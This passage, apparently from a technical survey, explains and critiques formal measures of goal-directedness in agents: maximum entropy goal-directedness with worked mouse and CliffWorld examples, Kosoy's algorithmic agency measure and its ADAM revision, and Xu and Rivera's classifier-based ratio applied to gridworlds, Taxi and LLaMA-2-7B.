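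For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, knowing the goal shortens the description of its behaviour by 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, per episode. If it takes 10 bits to state that the mouse wants cheese, including that statement makes the total description shorter after 36 episodes.

| How often the mouse gets the cheese | MEG in nats | MEG in bits | Episodes needed to repay 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
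| 50% | 0 | 0 | never |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 345 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.28 | 36 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.53 | 19 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 | 10 |

The numbers of episodes are averages. Each success by the 80% mouse saves 0.68 bits and each failure adds 1.32, so 36 episodes save 10 bits on average, give or take about 5. A full description must also include β. One fitted number takes roughly half of log2(n) bits for n episodes, or nearly 3 bits here, which raises the break-even point to 46 episodes.

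MEG leaves out L(H), so it ignores the length of the utility function's description. This does little harm when the full policy is known and the goal is simple, but it matters when someone estimates MEG from a few recorded episodes, as the method allows. From a single episode, a mouse that chooses by coin toss gets the full 0.69, because an infinite β predicts the episode perfectly if the mouse reached the cheese, and a β of minus infinity does if it didn't. Grünwald illustrates the same problem with a curve that has as many adjustable coefficients as there are data points, which passes through every point but predicts new ones badly. Subtracting 10 bits for the utility function's description would prevent the mistake, because one episode can save at most 1 bit.

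Like Xu and Rivera's ratio, MEG does not compare goals with simple reactions. The rule "go towards the smell of cheese" predicts the perfect mouse's behaviour as well as any goal does and is about as short, yet the mouse still gets the maximum MEG score. A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts the policy well, but not that the goal describes it more briefly than a simple reaction would.

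### Which variables the goal may mention

MEG does not penalise complicated utility functions, so it addresses the vacuity objection by restricting which variables the utility function can depend on. The person running the test picks a set of target variables, and the score for that set is the highest that any utility function of those variables achieves.

If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions: one prefers cheese, one prefers no cheese, and one is indifferent. Shah's function is not among them, because it refers to the mouse's movements. A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. None of the three functions predicts its behaviour better than guessing, so the mouse scores 0. If the target is instead the square where the mouse ends up, the same mouse scores 0.69.

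The defence fails if the targets include the system's own actions and the situations in which it takes them. Shah's function can then be used again to make any given deterministic policy the only optimal one, so every such policy gets the maximum score.

For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs. The text is the model's action, so some utility function of prompts and replies will always fit. This is true even though language models usually pick their words partly at random, because we can set the utility of each reply to the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With β = 1, the predictor then reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, and the score measures only how predictable the text is. Reducing the randomness would raise the score whatever the text was about. A better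 choice is something the text affects. For a content recommender, this could be its users' preferences, even if nobody has a clear idea of how the system might be trying to change them.

Excluding actions doesn't remove every contrived goal. For example, suppose a robot crosses a grid along a winding track that never touches itself. A utility function over squares can penalise every square off the track and reward each square on it slightly more than the one before. Following the track is then the only optimal behaviour, and the robot gets the maximum score for the journey. Penalising the utility function's length would expose this goal as contrived, because the function has to encode the track. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative to restricting the variables, but it's possible to use both.

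If a system strongly pursues something that nobody thought to measure, leaving out that variable may make its score misleadingly low. The score also depends on how many values a variable can take, so recording a target as yes or no can give a different score from recording it in detail.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of targets. Suppose the mouse's sense of smell locates the cheese correctly 80% of the time and the mouse always follows it. If the model of the situation contains only the true position of the cheese, the mouse looks unreliable and scores 0.19. If it contains what the mouse smelled, following the smell is the only optimal policy and the score is 0.69. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that MEG doesn't distinguish having a goal from having the capacity to reach it. MEG can separate the two when the mouse is limited by its information and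 the model includes that limit, but not when the mouse plans badly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* accounts for capacity more directly, by giving a weak agent that does its best the maximum score even if it fails to solve the task perfectly.

### Goals that stand in for later ones

An agent with a long-term goal usually has to bring about intermediate results first. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about when these results look like goals in their own right, which they call pseudo-terminal goals. If the system's decisions give no further information about a later target T once we know the values of some variables S, then the system's score for S is at least as high as its score for T.

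The proof converts any utility function of T into one of S by giving each value of S the average utility of T when S takes that value. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so the most random policies and the predictions are also the same. For example, suppose the mouse wants to be full in an hour. Eating the cheese makes it full 90% of the time, and missing the cheese leaves it hungry. Assigning a utility of 0.9 to having the cheese and 0 to missing it predicts the same moves as assigning 1 to being full and 0 to being hungry.

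An observer therefore doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead, since a system that is goal-directed towards next week's state must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's. But S has to include everything through which the decisions affect T. If the mouse could also fill up on grain at the other end of the corridor, knowing whether it ate the cheese would not be enough.

The theorem also means that a high score can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese for its own sake from one that wants to be full. Moving the target closer to the decisions in this way, as from fullness to cheese, never lowers the score, so someone could keep moving it until the target was the action itself and its situation, where every deterministic policy scores the maximum.

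### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of blowing the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gets 10 points for each step in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

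In one experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal region to two, three or four squares along the top row and down the last column. For each version, they computed an optimal policy and measured its MEG twice. For known-utility MEG, they used the environment's rewards as the utility function. For unknown-utility MEG, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to find a utility function of the squares. Training starts from random weights, so they averaged the results over several runs.

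| Length of the goal region | Known-utility MEG (nats) | Unknown-utility MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

All four policies are optimal, but the known-utility score roughly halves as the goal region grows. A simpler example is a mouse that always turns left in a corridor with cheese at both ends. It would get cheese either way, so a utility function that rewards all cheese equally doesn't predict which way it turns, and scores 0. One that rewards only the left-hand cheese predicts every turn and scores 0.69. Similarly, the CliffWorld agent always heads for the nearest part of a large goal region. The environment's rewards don't favour that part enough to predict this behaviour precisely, but the network can learn a utility function that rewards only the nearest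 squares.

Unknown-utility MEG therefore stays high, but it does so by attributing to the policy a narrower goal than the one the researchers optimised it for. The known-utility score declines overall but rises slightly from three squares to four. This rise isn't noise between runs, because the calculation has no random starting point.

The first row of the table illustrates the lower bound. The environment's rewards are a utility function of the squares, so the best utility function of that kind must score at least 37.8. The search averaged 34.3, so it usually fell several nats short of the best score.

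These scores are large enough to offset the description length of a fairly detailed utility function. Giving each of the 40 squares one of 16 levels of utility takes 160 bits. If 16 levels were enough to keep the score at 34.3 nats, or about 49 bits, an episode, the function would save more bits than it takes to describe within four episodes.

The second experiment varied the policy instead of the task. The agent moved at random in a fraction of steps and took the best action in the rest.

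| Share of random moves | Known-utility MEG (nats) | Unknown-utility MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the policy becomes random, as they should, but the known-utility score drops from 37.8 to 2.4 at an error rate of just 10%. With four actions and that error rate, a planner that assigns equal probability to every mistake keeps about 69% of the saving from perfect play. The unknown-utility score of 26.1 is roughly in line with that. The known-utility score falls far more steeply, and MacDermott and colleagues don't comment on it.

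Part of the reason may be that a Boltzmann predictor assigns low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of utility, whereas this agent steps off the cliff as readily as it makes a harmless detour. Suppose an agent faces two decisions, each between two actions, and picks the wrong action 10% of the time in both. A mistake loses 1 point in the first decision and 10 in the second. No single β fits both. The best β gives the right action a probability of 57% in the first decision and 93% in the second, for a total score of 0.46 nats, compared with 0.74 if both mistakes lost the same number of points. A network that can set the utility function avoids this problem by making the two losses about equal. It is unclear whether this effect is large enough to explain the CliffWorld result, or whether the two experiments also differed in some other setting.

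### Testing whether behaviour adapts

Observing the optimal policy in CliffWorld doesn't reveal whether the agent wants the whole goal region or only the nearest squares. Blocking the nearest squares might show that it wants the whole region, if the agent noticed and went to the others. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of change to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

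In the paper's example, a mouse on ice slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is an agent will start going left. It will also reverse its choice if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. The experimenter can then find out what the mouse wants by removing causal links. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

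Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to *Agents and Devices*, which defines agents by compression. The first is that a system with a single choice between two actions already has a description too short for any goal to shorten. MEG largely avoids this problem because it measures prediction over repeated episodes, so even 0.28 bits per episode accumulates. The second is that compression considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

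The second objection applies to MEG. If we treat the rock's size as a choice among 100 possible sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock scores ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Varying the pipe's width corrects this mistake. Across 100 equally likely widths, the rock blocks the pipe 1% of the time, no better than guessing, so its score drops to 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that measuring MEG under such interventions might separate true goals from accidental ones, and leave it to future work.

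Requiring adaptation excludes many systems that people would call goal-directed. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Most trained policies don't adapt either, because their behaviour is fixed once training ends. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as part of the agent and deny that the trained policy alone is one. That is little help to someone who wants to know how goal-directed a finished network is, whereas MEG at least gives the network a score.

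MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the earlier definition for depending on labels. The modeller must mark some variables as mechanisms, meaning settings that govern how other variables behave. Whether a mouse counts as an agent then depends on whether the modeller marks such variables, even if its causes and effects stay the same. MEG doesn't use these labels, and it gives a degree instead of a yes or no. Both approaches still depend on which variables the model contains. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model omits what an agent ultimately wants, their method will identify the things that lead to it as the goal, much as the theorem on pseudo-terminal goals would suggest.

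### What the calculation requires

Calculating MEG requires finding out what an agent with a given goal would do, which means running other policies in the same environment and measuring the results. A simulator is enough for this, and a full causal model isn't needed. The calculation is impossible for a system known only from its past behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the measure becomes intractable when agents have to reason about each other's reasoning. In their example, two mice compete for the same cheese, and each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment avoids this regress, but the predictor then assumes that the first mouse knows this policy. A mouse that sensibly expected a bluff and was wrong will therefore look less goal-directed than it is.

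Soft value iteration goes through every state and action, which is feasible for 40 squares but not for a robot that sees through a camera. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and describe them as preliminary. They suggest that neural networks and sampling could extend the method to larger problems, but warn that the method may be intractable in environments with many dimensions.

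The score also depends on which situations the policy encounters. Two robots could have identical policies except in the first square, where one turns left and the other turns right. The left turn leads to a maze, which both would solve perfectly, and the right turn leads to an open hall, where both would move at random. If the maze takes 100 moves and each move has one best option out of four, the first robot scores about 139 nats. The second scores close to 0, although it would do just as well in the maze. Running more episodes won't change this, because the second robot never enters the maze.

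Under strong assumptions, experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists these assumptions: the observer sees everything, the agent is an optimal maximiser that generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. The paper describes the full set as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. MEG does not require optimal behaviour, but it still needs suitable environments.

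## Comparing a policy with every policy that does as well

A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the highest possible MEG, even though the rule "go towards the smell" is as short as any goal and works just as well. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposed a measure that gives this mouse a score close to zero. A policy scores highly on this measure if its goal takes few bits to state but even the simplest policy that achieves the goal at least as well takes many.

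### The definition

In Kosoy's setting, each reward lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The utility is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less. The agent's beliefs about its environment form a prior, ζ. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U for which

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

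holds for every policy π′ that earns at least as much expected utility as π when the world behaves as ζ predicts. C is a complexity in bits that includes the cost of computation. ζ₀ is a fixed prior that favours simple environments, and D is a charge in bits for beliefs that differ from it. The score of π is the highest g that any choice of ζ and U allows.

Comparing π with its rivals discounts complexity that doesn't help achieve the goal. If the robot on the 10 by 10 grid breaks its ties without a pattern, its policy contains 81 bits of tie-breaking. A rival that always moves along the column first reaches the goal square just as quickly without those bits, so they don't raise the robot's score. Similarly, a long list of random moves is complex, but it does badly at any simple goal, and some simple policy does at least as well.

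The comparison can lower a score but not raise it, because π is always one of the policies compared. It doesn't on its own remove the limit set by K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + c, which prevents any goal from shortening the description by more than a constant. The bounded version of Kosoy's measure avoids this limit by penalising computation, and the unbounded version avoids it by using a prior that no program can compute.

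### Charging for beliefs

The term C(U) excludes Shah's function for the twitching robot, and Kosoy intended D to exclude contrived beliefs, such as the one about the trapdoors. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average, weighted by the probabilities in ζ₀, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each hypothesis is under ζ₀ than under ζ. The same prior can be written as a mixture of hypotheses in many ways, so Kosoy uses the one that gives the smallest D. If ζ gives zero probability to events that are possible under ζ₀, D is infinite, which excludes agents with such priors.

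Kosoy concluded that nobody can cheat by writing the policy into the prior. But with the two priors in the order she gives, the penalty D is too small to prevent this. Suppose a robot follows an arbitrary pattern that takes 10,000 bits to describe. Its prior gives 99.9% probability to the hypothesis that any departure from the pattern leads to a trapdoor, and the other 0.1% to ζ₀. D is then at most log2(1000), or about 10 bits, however long the pattern is. Let U reward every step outside a trapdoor, with later steps counting for almost as much as earlier ones. Any policy that does as well must then follow the pattern nearly to the end, so the robot could score close to 10,000.

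Swapping the two priors would fix this. The penalty would then be roughly the number of bits needed to pick out the world with the trapdoors, which contains the pattern. Kosoy's later definition solves the problem differently.

### Five resources

To define C, Kosoy treats a policy as a machine with a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads an observation, updates its state and produces an action, possibly with some randomness. A circuit of logic gates carries out each step, and a program prints the circuit. This gives five quantities that can count towards C.

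| Resource | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Description | Length of the program that prints the circuit |
| Running time | Size of the circuit |
| Running memory | Depth of the circuit, or the bits needed to record the internal state, whichever is larger |
| Preparation time | Time the program takes to print the circuit |
| Preparation memory | Memory the program needs |

Kosoy compares the resources for running a policy to those for using a trained system, and the resources for preparing it to those for training the system. C is a weighted sum of all five quantities, using the logarithm of each time. Kosoy suggests fixing the weight on description at 1, and some of the other weights can be zero.

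As with the speed priors, the logarithm makes searching for an answer by trial and error cost about as much as storing it.

The utility function's complexity is defined in the same way, using a program that prints a discount rate for later rewards, a circuit that keeps track of the history, and a circuit that turns the first circuit's output into a reward.

### A puzzle that only brute force can solve

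Suppose a policy's only task is to output a string of 1,000 bits that a given function turns into all zeros. Exactly one string works, and the fastest way to find it is to try strings one by one. The function takes 200 bits to state. Running it once takes about a million steps, which adds 20 bits. The utility is 1 for the right string and 0 for any other. The environment plays no part, so ζ can equal ζ₀ and D is zero.

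| Cost in bits | Time charged | Time free |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that stores the answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Policy that stores half and searches for the rest | 1,220 | 700 |
| Policy that searches for the whole answer | 1,220 | 200 |
| Cheapest successful policy | 1,000 | 200 |
| Utility function | 220 | 200 |
| g | 780 | 0 |

The table leaves out memory and the few bits needed for loops and printing. If the complexity measure counts running time, every successful policy needs at least about 1,000 bits, and g is 780. If it doesn't, a short program can try every string, so the policy is hardly more complex than the function and g falls to roughly zero.

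A policy that stores the answer scores as highly as one that searches for it, because the score depends on how hard the behaviour would be to produce by the easiest available method, regardless of how the policy actually produced it.

The score g also depends on the penalty for computing time. At half the penalty, the full search totals 710 bits and the function 210, so g is 500. At double the penalty, storing the answer still takes 1,000 bits but the function totals 240, so g is 760, which is 20 bits lower than at the original penalty. Kosoy thinks that raising penalties can lower g by no more than a constant. The 20-bit drop comes from the larger penalty for running the function, so the constant probably has to depend on the utility function.

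One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that they exist. Kosoy (2023) notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that recent research connects their existence with the difficulty of calculating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity.

No physical computer could try 2^1000 strings either. A real system could output the answer only if it had help, for example from someone who chose the answer and then built the function around it. A computation of 10^26 steps adds only 86 bits. If the score ignores memory use, any policy a learning program can produce in that time scores at most the length of the program and its data, plus little more than a hundred bits for preparing and running the policy. So counting time opens a large gap in principle, but only a small one for most systems anyone could build.

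### The link to optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier defined optimisation power by the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one an agent brought about. If the share is one in 2^n, the agent has n bits of optimisation power. Kosoy observes that with U and ζ fixed, her g is essentially the same quantity if the outcomes are the policies themselves, each weighted by 2^(−C).

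In the puzzle, the simplest successful policy has a weight of about 2^(−1000) and accounts for much of the total weight of all successful policies. Outputting the right answer therefore takes about 1,000 bits of optimisation. Kosoy's measure subtracts the 220 bits for the goal. Without that subtraction, any string of 1,000 random bits would show just as much optimisation power relative to the goal of outputting exactly that string.

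### A utility function wrapped around the policy

Another researcher doubted that the definition escaped the vacuity objection, because adding a few lines of code to any deterministic policy's program turns it into a reward function like Shah's that is barely more complex than the policy.

Kosoy replied that this is why her measure rejects such functions. If U is about as complex as π, then g is about 0. g is high only if π is much more complex than U.

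The other researcher then asked how that could happen, because if a few extra lines can turn the reward function back into the policy, then C(π) ≤ C(U) + e for some small e. Kosoy answered that this holds for the wrapped function but not for every utility function. In the puzzle, the wrapped function, which rewards exactly the right 1,000 bits, has a complexity of about 1,000 and gives a g of 0, whereas the original function has a complexity of 220 and gives a g of 780. Copying the answer out of the wrapped function takes almost no time, but finding it from the original takes up to 2^1000 attempts. If C ignored computing time, the objection would apply to the original function too.

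### Unlimited computation

Kosoy initially thought her definition made sense only if it penalized computation. She later corrected this and gave an unbounded version, which replaces C with Kolmogorov complexity K and uses the Solomonoff prior as ζ₀.

The inequality for K(π) assumes that the planner can finish its calculation. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, like K, even though every hypothesis in it is a program. The best policy under this prior can therefore be uncomputable, in which case no program computes it and the inequality doesn't apply.

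If no computable policy earns as much expected utility as π, then g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed. Such a policy must be optimal, because if another policy did better, a close enough computable approximation to it would also beat π.

Every computable policy has a finite score, but there is no upper limit on these scores. For example, a computable policy can score at least 1,000 on any goal U for which no computable policy is optimal. Only finitely many policies have programs shorter than K(U) + 1,000 bits, and all of them fall short of the optimum. Some computable policy comes closer to the optimum than any of them, so any policy that does at least as well as this one needs a program of at least K(U) + 1,000 bits.

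Kosoy contrasts this measure with Legg–Hutter intelligence. Leike and Hutter showed that an agent that does nothing can rank near the top by that older measure if the reference machine is badly chosen. According to Kosoy, changing the machine shifts g by at most a constant and never changes which policies have infinite g. If a rigged machine makes AIXI computable, that version of AIXI has a finite g, because a policy's g cannot exceed the policy's complexity.

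Legg–Hutter intelligence also treats reward as one of the agent's observations. A system that pursues something else may ignore the reward and get a low score. Kosoy's measure doesn't assume a fixed goal, since it uses whichever utility function gives the highest g.

### The 2023 version

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy renamed the measure the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. Xu and Rivera write out the formula, which in the notation used here is

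g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

M is a universal machine whose Solomonoff prior serves as the agent's beliefs. The minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility under that prior is at least as high as that of π. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both U and M, so information they share counts only once.

The main change is that K(U, M) replaces the divergence D. This stops the trick with the trapdoors, because a machine that makes the contrived world very probable has to contain the pattern, so its description is about as long as the pattern. The change also makes it easy to show that the choice of language has a limited effect. The agent's beliefs now come from M, which is part of the maximisation, so switching the language used to measure lengths changes only the two K terms, each by at most a constant. In the original version, switching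 languages also changed ζ₀, and Kosoy stated the result without proving it.

Xu and Rivera correctly explain the formula as a difference in complexity, but then describe g as roughly the complexity of the simplest utility function that describes the policy well. The puzzle is a counterexample, because its utility function takes 220 bits to describe and g is 780. Kosoy's own interpretation is that g is how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency.

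Because K measures only program length, the score again ignores how much computation a policy uses, which produces some odd results. A contributor to the discussion of ADAM considered a computable approximation to AIXI in which a setting n controls the accuracy. Its program needs a fixed number of bits for the algorithm, plus K(U) and K(n). The Ackermann function grows faster than any fixed stack of exponentials, so applying it to an ordinary number k gives an enormous n that takes only about log2(k) bits to specify. If k is a million, that is about 20 bits. The policy would then optimise far better than anything physically possible, but by the contributor's informal argument its g would be at most about 20 plus some constants.

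Kosoy agreed and said she expected the unbounded measure to be only a toy model. A realistic version would replace K with a complexity measure that includes computation, such as her earlier C. She would prefer to base it on a prior that contains rich models of the world but still allows fast planning, though no one has yet found such a prior.

### How rare high scores are

Because g can't exceed K(π), a short program can't deterministically output a policy with a high g. Coin tosses easily produce complex policies, but Kosoy expects most of those to have low g. The puzzle shows why, since fewer than 2^221 functions can be described in 220 bits or less. If each has a single right answer, at most one in 2^779 strings of 1,000 bits solves any of them.

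Kosoy originally conjectured that if a random procedure generates policies, their average g is at most proportional to the procedure's complexity. In the 2023 text, she makes a similar conjecture about programs that receive random coin tosses. Xu and Rivera state as a fact that random policies score close to zero, but this remains a conjecture for policies in general.

It is also unclear which scores are possible. Kosoy wants a hierarchy theorem, which would give an increasing series of values such that some policy's score lies between each value and the next. Policies that need only a finite memory have a simple upper limit on g. A machine with 100 internal states, two possible observations and four actions needs a next state for each of the 200 combinations of state and observation, at 6.6 bits each, and an action for each state, at 2 bits each. Its policy takes about 1,530 bits to describe,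 and g can't be much higher than that. Whether some policies come close to this kind of limit is an open problem.

### Recovering the goal

Kosoy hopes that we can infer a policy's goal from the policy itself if it is sufficiently goal-directed, although Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't reveal a goal. Her original conjecture was that if a policy has a very high g under two different pairs of utility function and prior, the best policy for either pair should be nearly the best for the other. She later wrote that she thought this formal statement was false, though another version might be true.

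A critic objected that the conjecture wouldn't identify the utility function, because two different functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, and for that it doesn't matter which of the two functions is the real one. This is easy if the observed policy is already perfect, since one can copy it. The interesting case is when the agent does as well as its limited computing power allows, and a helper with more computing power has to do better.

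In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy simplifies the problem by fixing the prior. The candidate goals are then the utility functions that reach or nearly reach the maximum in the formula. For a highly goal-directed agent, the true goal gives a large g, so a utility function built from the policy itself is ruled out because its g is near zero. Kosoy doesn't expect a unique answer for every system. For example, she says there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock.

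For perfectly goal-directed policies, Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two utility functions, the functions are locally equivalent. This means that in the neighbourhood of any outcome, multiplying one function by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. When a reader suggested changing a utility function far away from anything the policy does, Kosoy replied in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". If we set to zero the utility of everything after an action that the policy never chooses, the policy is still optimal, but the new function is no longer equivalent to the original.

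One repair she suggested was to let the utility depend only on what the agent observes, not on its actions. The reader found a problem with this too. Suppose an agent succeeds k times in a row before its first failure. One function assigns this a utility of 1 − 2^(−k), and another assigns 1 − 3^(−k). For k = 1, 2 and 3, the values are 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 under the first function and 2/3, 8/9 and 26/27 under the second. Both functions favour longer runs, and under a suitable prior, always taking the same action is the best policy for both. But no rescaling turns one set of values into the other, because the gaps between successive values shrink at different rates.

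This counterexample uses a very simple policy, whose g is close to zero. The conjecture could still hold for policies with infinite g, although the reader suspected the same problem would appear there.

Kosoy wants to use the inferred goal in an AI that pursues a person's aims better than the person can. She points out that the inference may be exact only as g becomes infinite, but a person with infinite g would already act optimally and need no help. For any finite g, mistakes about the goal could cancel out the benefit of better planning. The AI therefore needs some other advantage, such as faster hardware. A later update to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists new publications from the wider research programme, but says the programme still has more open problems than researchers.

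### Why nobody can compute it in general

*Goal-directedness*, written by a researcher starting a project on the subject, picks out Kosoy's definition because it gives a numerical criterion that might be feasible to implement. But no program can calculate the unbounded version exactly. Xu and Rivera note that it requires searching through all utility functions and all universal machines. Even for a single utility function and machine, finding the simplest policy that does as well is uncomputable for the same reason K is, and a program can only approximate the expected utilities under a Solomonoff prior.

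Showing that a particular goal gives a low score is easier than showing that it gives a high one. To show that the goal of winning gives a Go program a low score, someone only has to find a simple program that plays just as well.

If running time is penalised, the search is finite in principle, because any program that runs for too long can be ruled out. For the puzzle, however, it could still involve about 2^1000 programs. Kosoy lists the amount of computation needed to evaluate g as an open problem. In practice, one could train smaller and smaller networks on a task until performance dropped, but the smallest successful network gives only an upper bound on the complexity of the simplest successful policy, and therefore on the g that this goal can provide.

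## Applying the measures to trained networks

Running the description-length test on a trained network requires a set of situations in which to observe the network, a class of utility functions it might be pursuing, a planner that can work out the best moves for each function, and a direct description of its behaviour for comparison. All four are easy to supply for a robot on a small grid, but much harder for a network that plays a video game from the screen or writes text.

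The test has to use a sample of situations, because a network's policy covers far more screens or prompts than anyone could list. The sample determines which goals the test can distinguish. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a game level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same moves, so the sample needs levels where the coin is somewhere else. As with MEG, the utility functions should depend on things the network affects, such as positions and objects, and not on its own outputs. The planner usually needs a simulator.

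### Why the weights are a poor direct description

A network's weights are too long to be a useful direct description of its behaviour, even though they reproduce it exactly and don't mention a goal. Almost any description based on a goal would be shorter. LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, has about 7 billion weights, which take 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. If such a network chose among four actions, encoding each move as if it were random would take 2 bits, so the weights would be the longer description until the network had made 56 billion moves.

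The number of weights in a network has little to do with its behaviour. A network that always moves up can have as many weights as one that solves mazes. An untrained network can have just as many, even though a short program and a seed would reproduce its pseudo-random weights. Counting weights therefore gives only an upper limit on the complexity of the policy.

One can get a lower limit by removing or rounding weights until the behaviour starts to change, or by training a much smaller network to imitate the original (distillation). A third option is a simple predictor that learns from the record as it goes. It assigns probabilities to the next move, encodes the actual move using those probabilities, and then updates. The description doesn't need to include the predictor's weights, because a receiver with the same training program can repeat every update. The direct mixture of Orseau and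 his co-authors works this way, with a table in place of a network.

Suppose a network with a million weights picks among four actions. A small imitator with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each (8,000 bits in total) predicts 95% of its actions. A goal and a planner take 1,020 bits together and predict 90%.

| Description, in bits | 10,000 moves | 100,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 20,000 | 200,000 |
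| The network's own weights | 16,000,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Small imitator and its errors | 11,656 | 44,564 |
| Goal, planner and their errors | 7,295 | 63,769 |

The goal-based description is shorter for about the first 27,000 moves. After that, the imitator's is shorter because it predicts each move slightly better. The network may still pursue a goal but make mistakes that follow a pattern. It would be fairer to train two imitators of the same size and give one of them the planner's recommended move as an extra input. The difference between their code lengths would show how much the goal contributes to predicting the moves.

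### Telling policies apart by how they were made

Xu and Rivera avoid the direct description by comparing ways of generating policies. Uniform policy sampling picks a random action for each state. Uniform reward sampling draws a random reward between −1 and 1 for every transition and then takes an optimal policy for those rewards. Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but leaves most transitions with almost no reward, so that sparse rewards stand in for simple goals. The goal-directedness of a policy π is a ratio such as

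G(π) = P(π | reward sampling) / P(π | uniform policy sampling).

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million policies (4^10). If one in a thousand random reward functions leads to a particular policy, its G is about 1,000, and the logarithm of G is about 10 bits. In this exact form, G measures compression, because its logarithm is the code length saved over a table of moves. A high G means that many of the sampled reward functions lead to the policy, but it doesn't identify one of them as the policy's own goal.

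There are too many reward functions to check them all, so Xu and Rivera estimate G with a classifier. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether to generate a policy from rewards or uniformly. Let a be the probability of getting π from rewards, and b the probability of getting it uniformly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that π came from rewards is c = a/(a + b), so c/(1 − c) = a/b, which is G. A classifier trained to distinguish the two sources estimates c, which gives an estimate of G for any policy. If it assigns a probability of 80% to a policy having come from rewards, the estimate of G is 4, or 2 bits.

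The estimate becomes unreliable for large ratios. A G of a million requires the classifier to output 0.999999, and small errors in an output that close to 1 change the ratio enormously. Xu and Rivera suggest splitting the calculation into smaller steps, for instance by comparing sparse rewards with dense ones, then dense rewards with random policies, and multiplying the two ratios.

The test used 10,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Every action had a fixed result, and every state had at least one action that left the system where it was. Half of the problems were paired with an optimal policy and the other half with a random one. The best single predictor of whether a policy was optimised or random was how often it stayed in the same state. A random policy does this at least a quarter of the time on average, whereas a policy optimised for random rewards can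 usually do better by moving to another state. Optimised policies also passed through states with more exits. Combining predictors raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

These clues were enough to distinguish optimised policies from random ones, but not sparse rewards from dense ones. The experiment therefore supports the part of the method that concerns optimisation, but not the part about simplicity. The classifier also used summary features, so its ratio applies to policies that share those features. A policy whose goal was to stay wherever it started would get a low score.

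The next test used Taxi, a simulated world of 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to separate the two groups. When they scrambled 70 to 80 actions in each of a set of policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings stayed roughly the same. The ratings also didn't change when they swapped north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off in every state, apparently because the taxi stayed put as often as before. Xu and Rivera call the Taxi results inconclusive and count this check as evidence against their classifiers.

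### Sparse and dense losses in a language model

For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced sparse and dense rewards with sparse and dense training losses. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. The dense loss scored the model's prediction of every token (a word or part of a word), while the sparse loss scored its predictions of only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text. They then used a classifier to estimate from a model's internal activations which loss it had been trained with.

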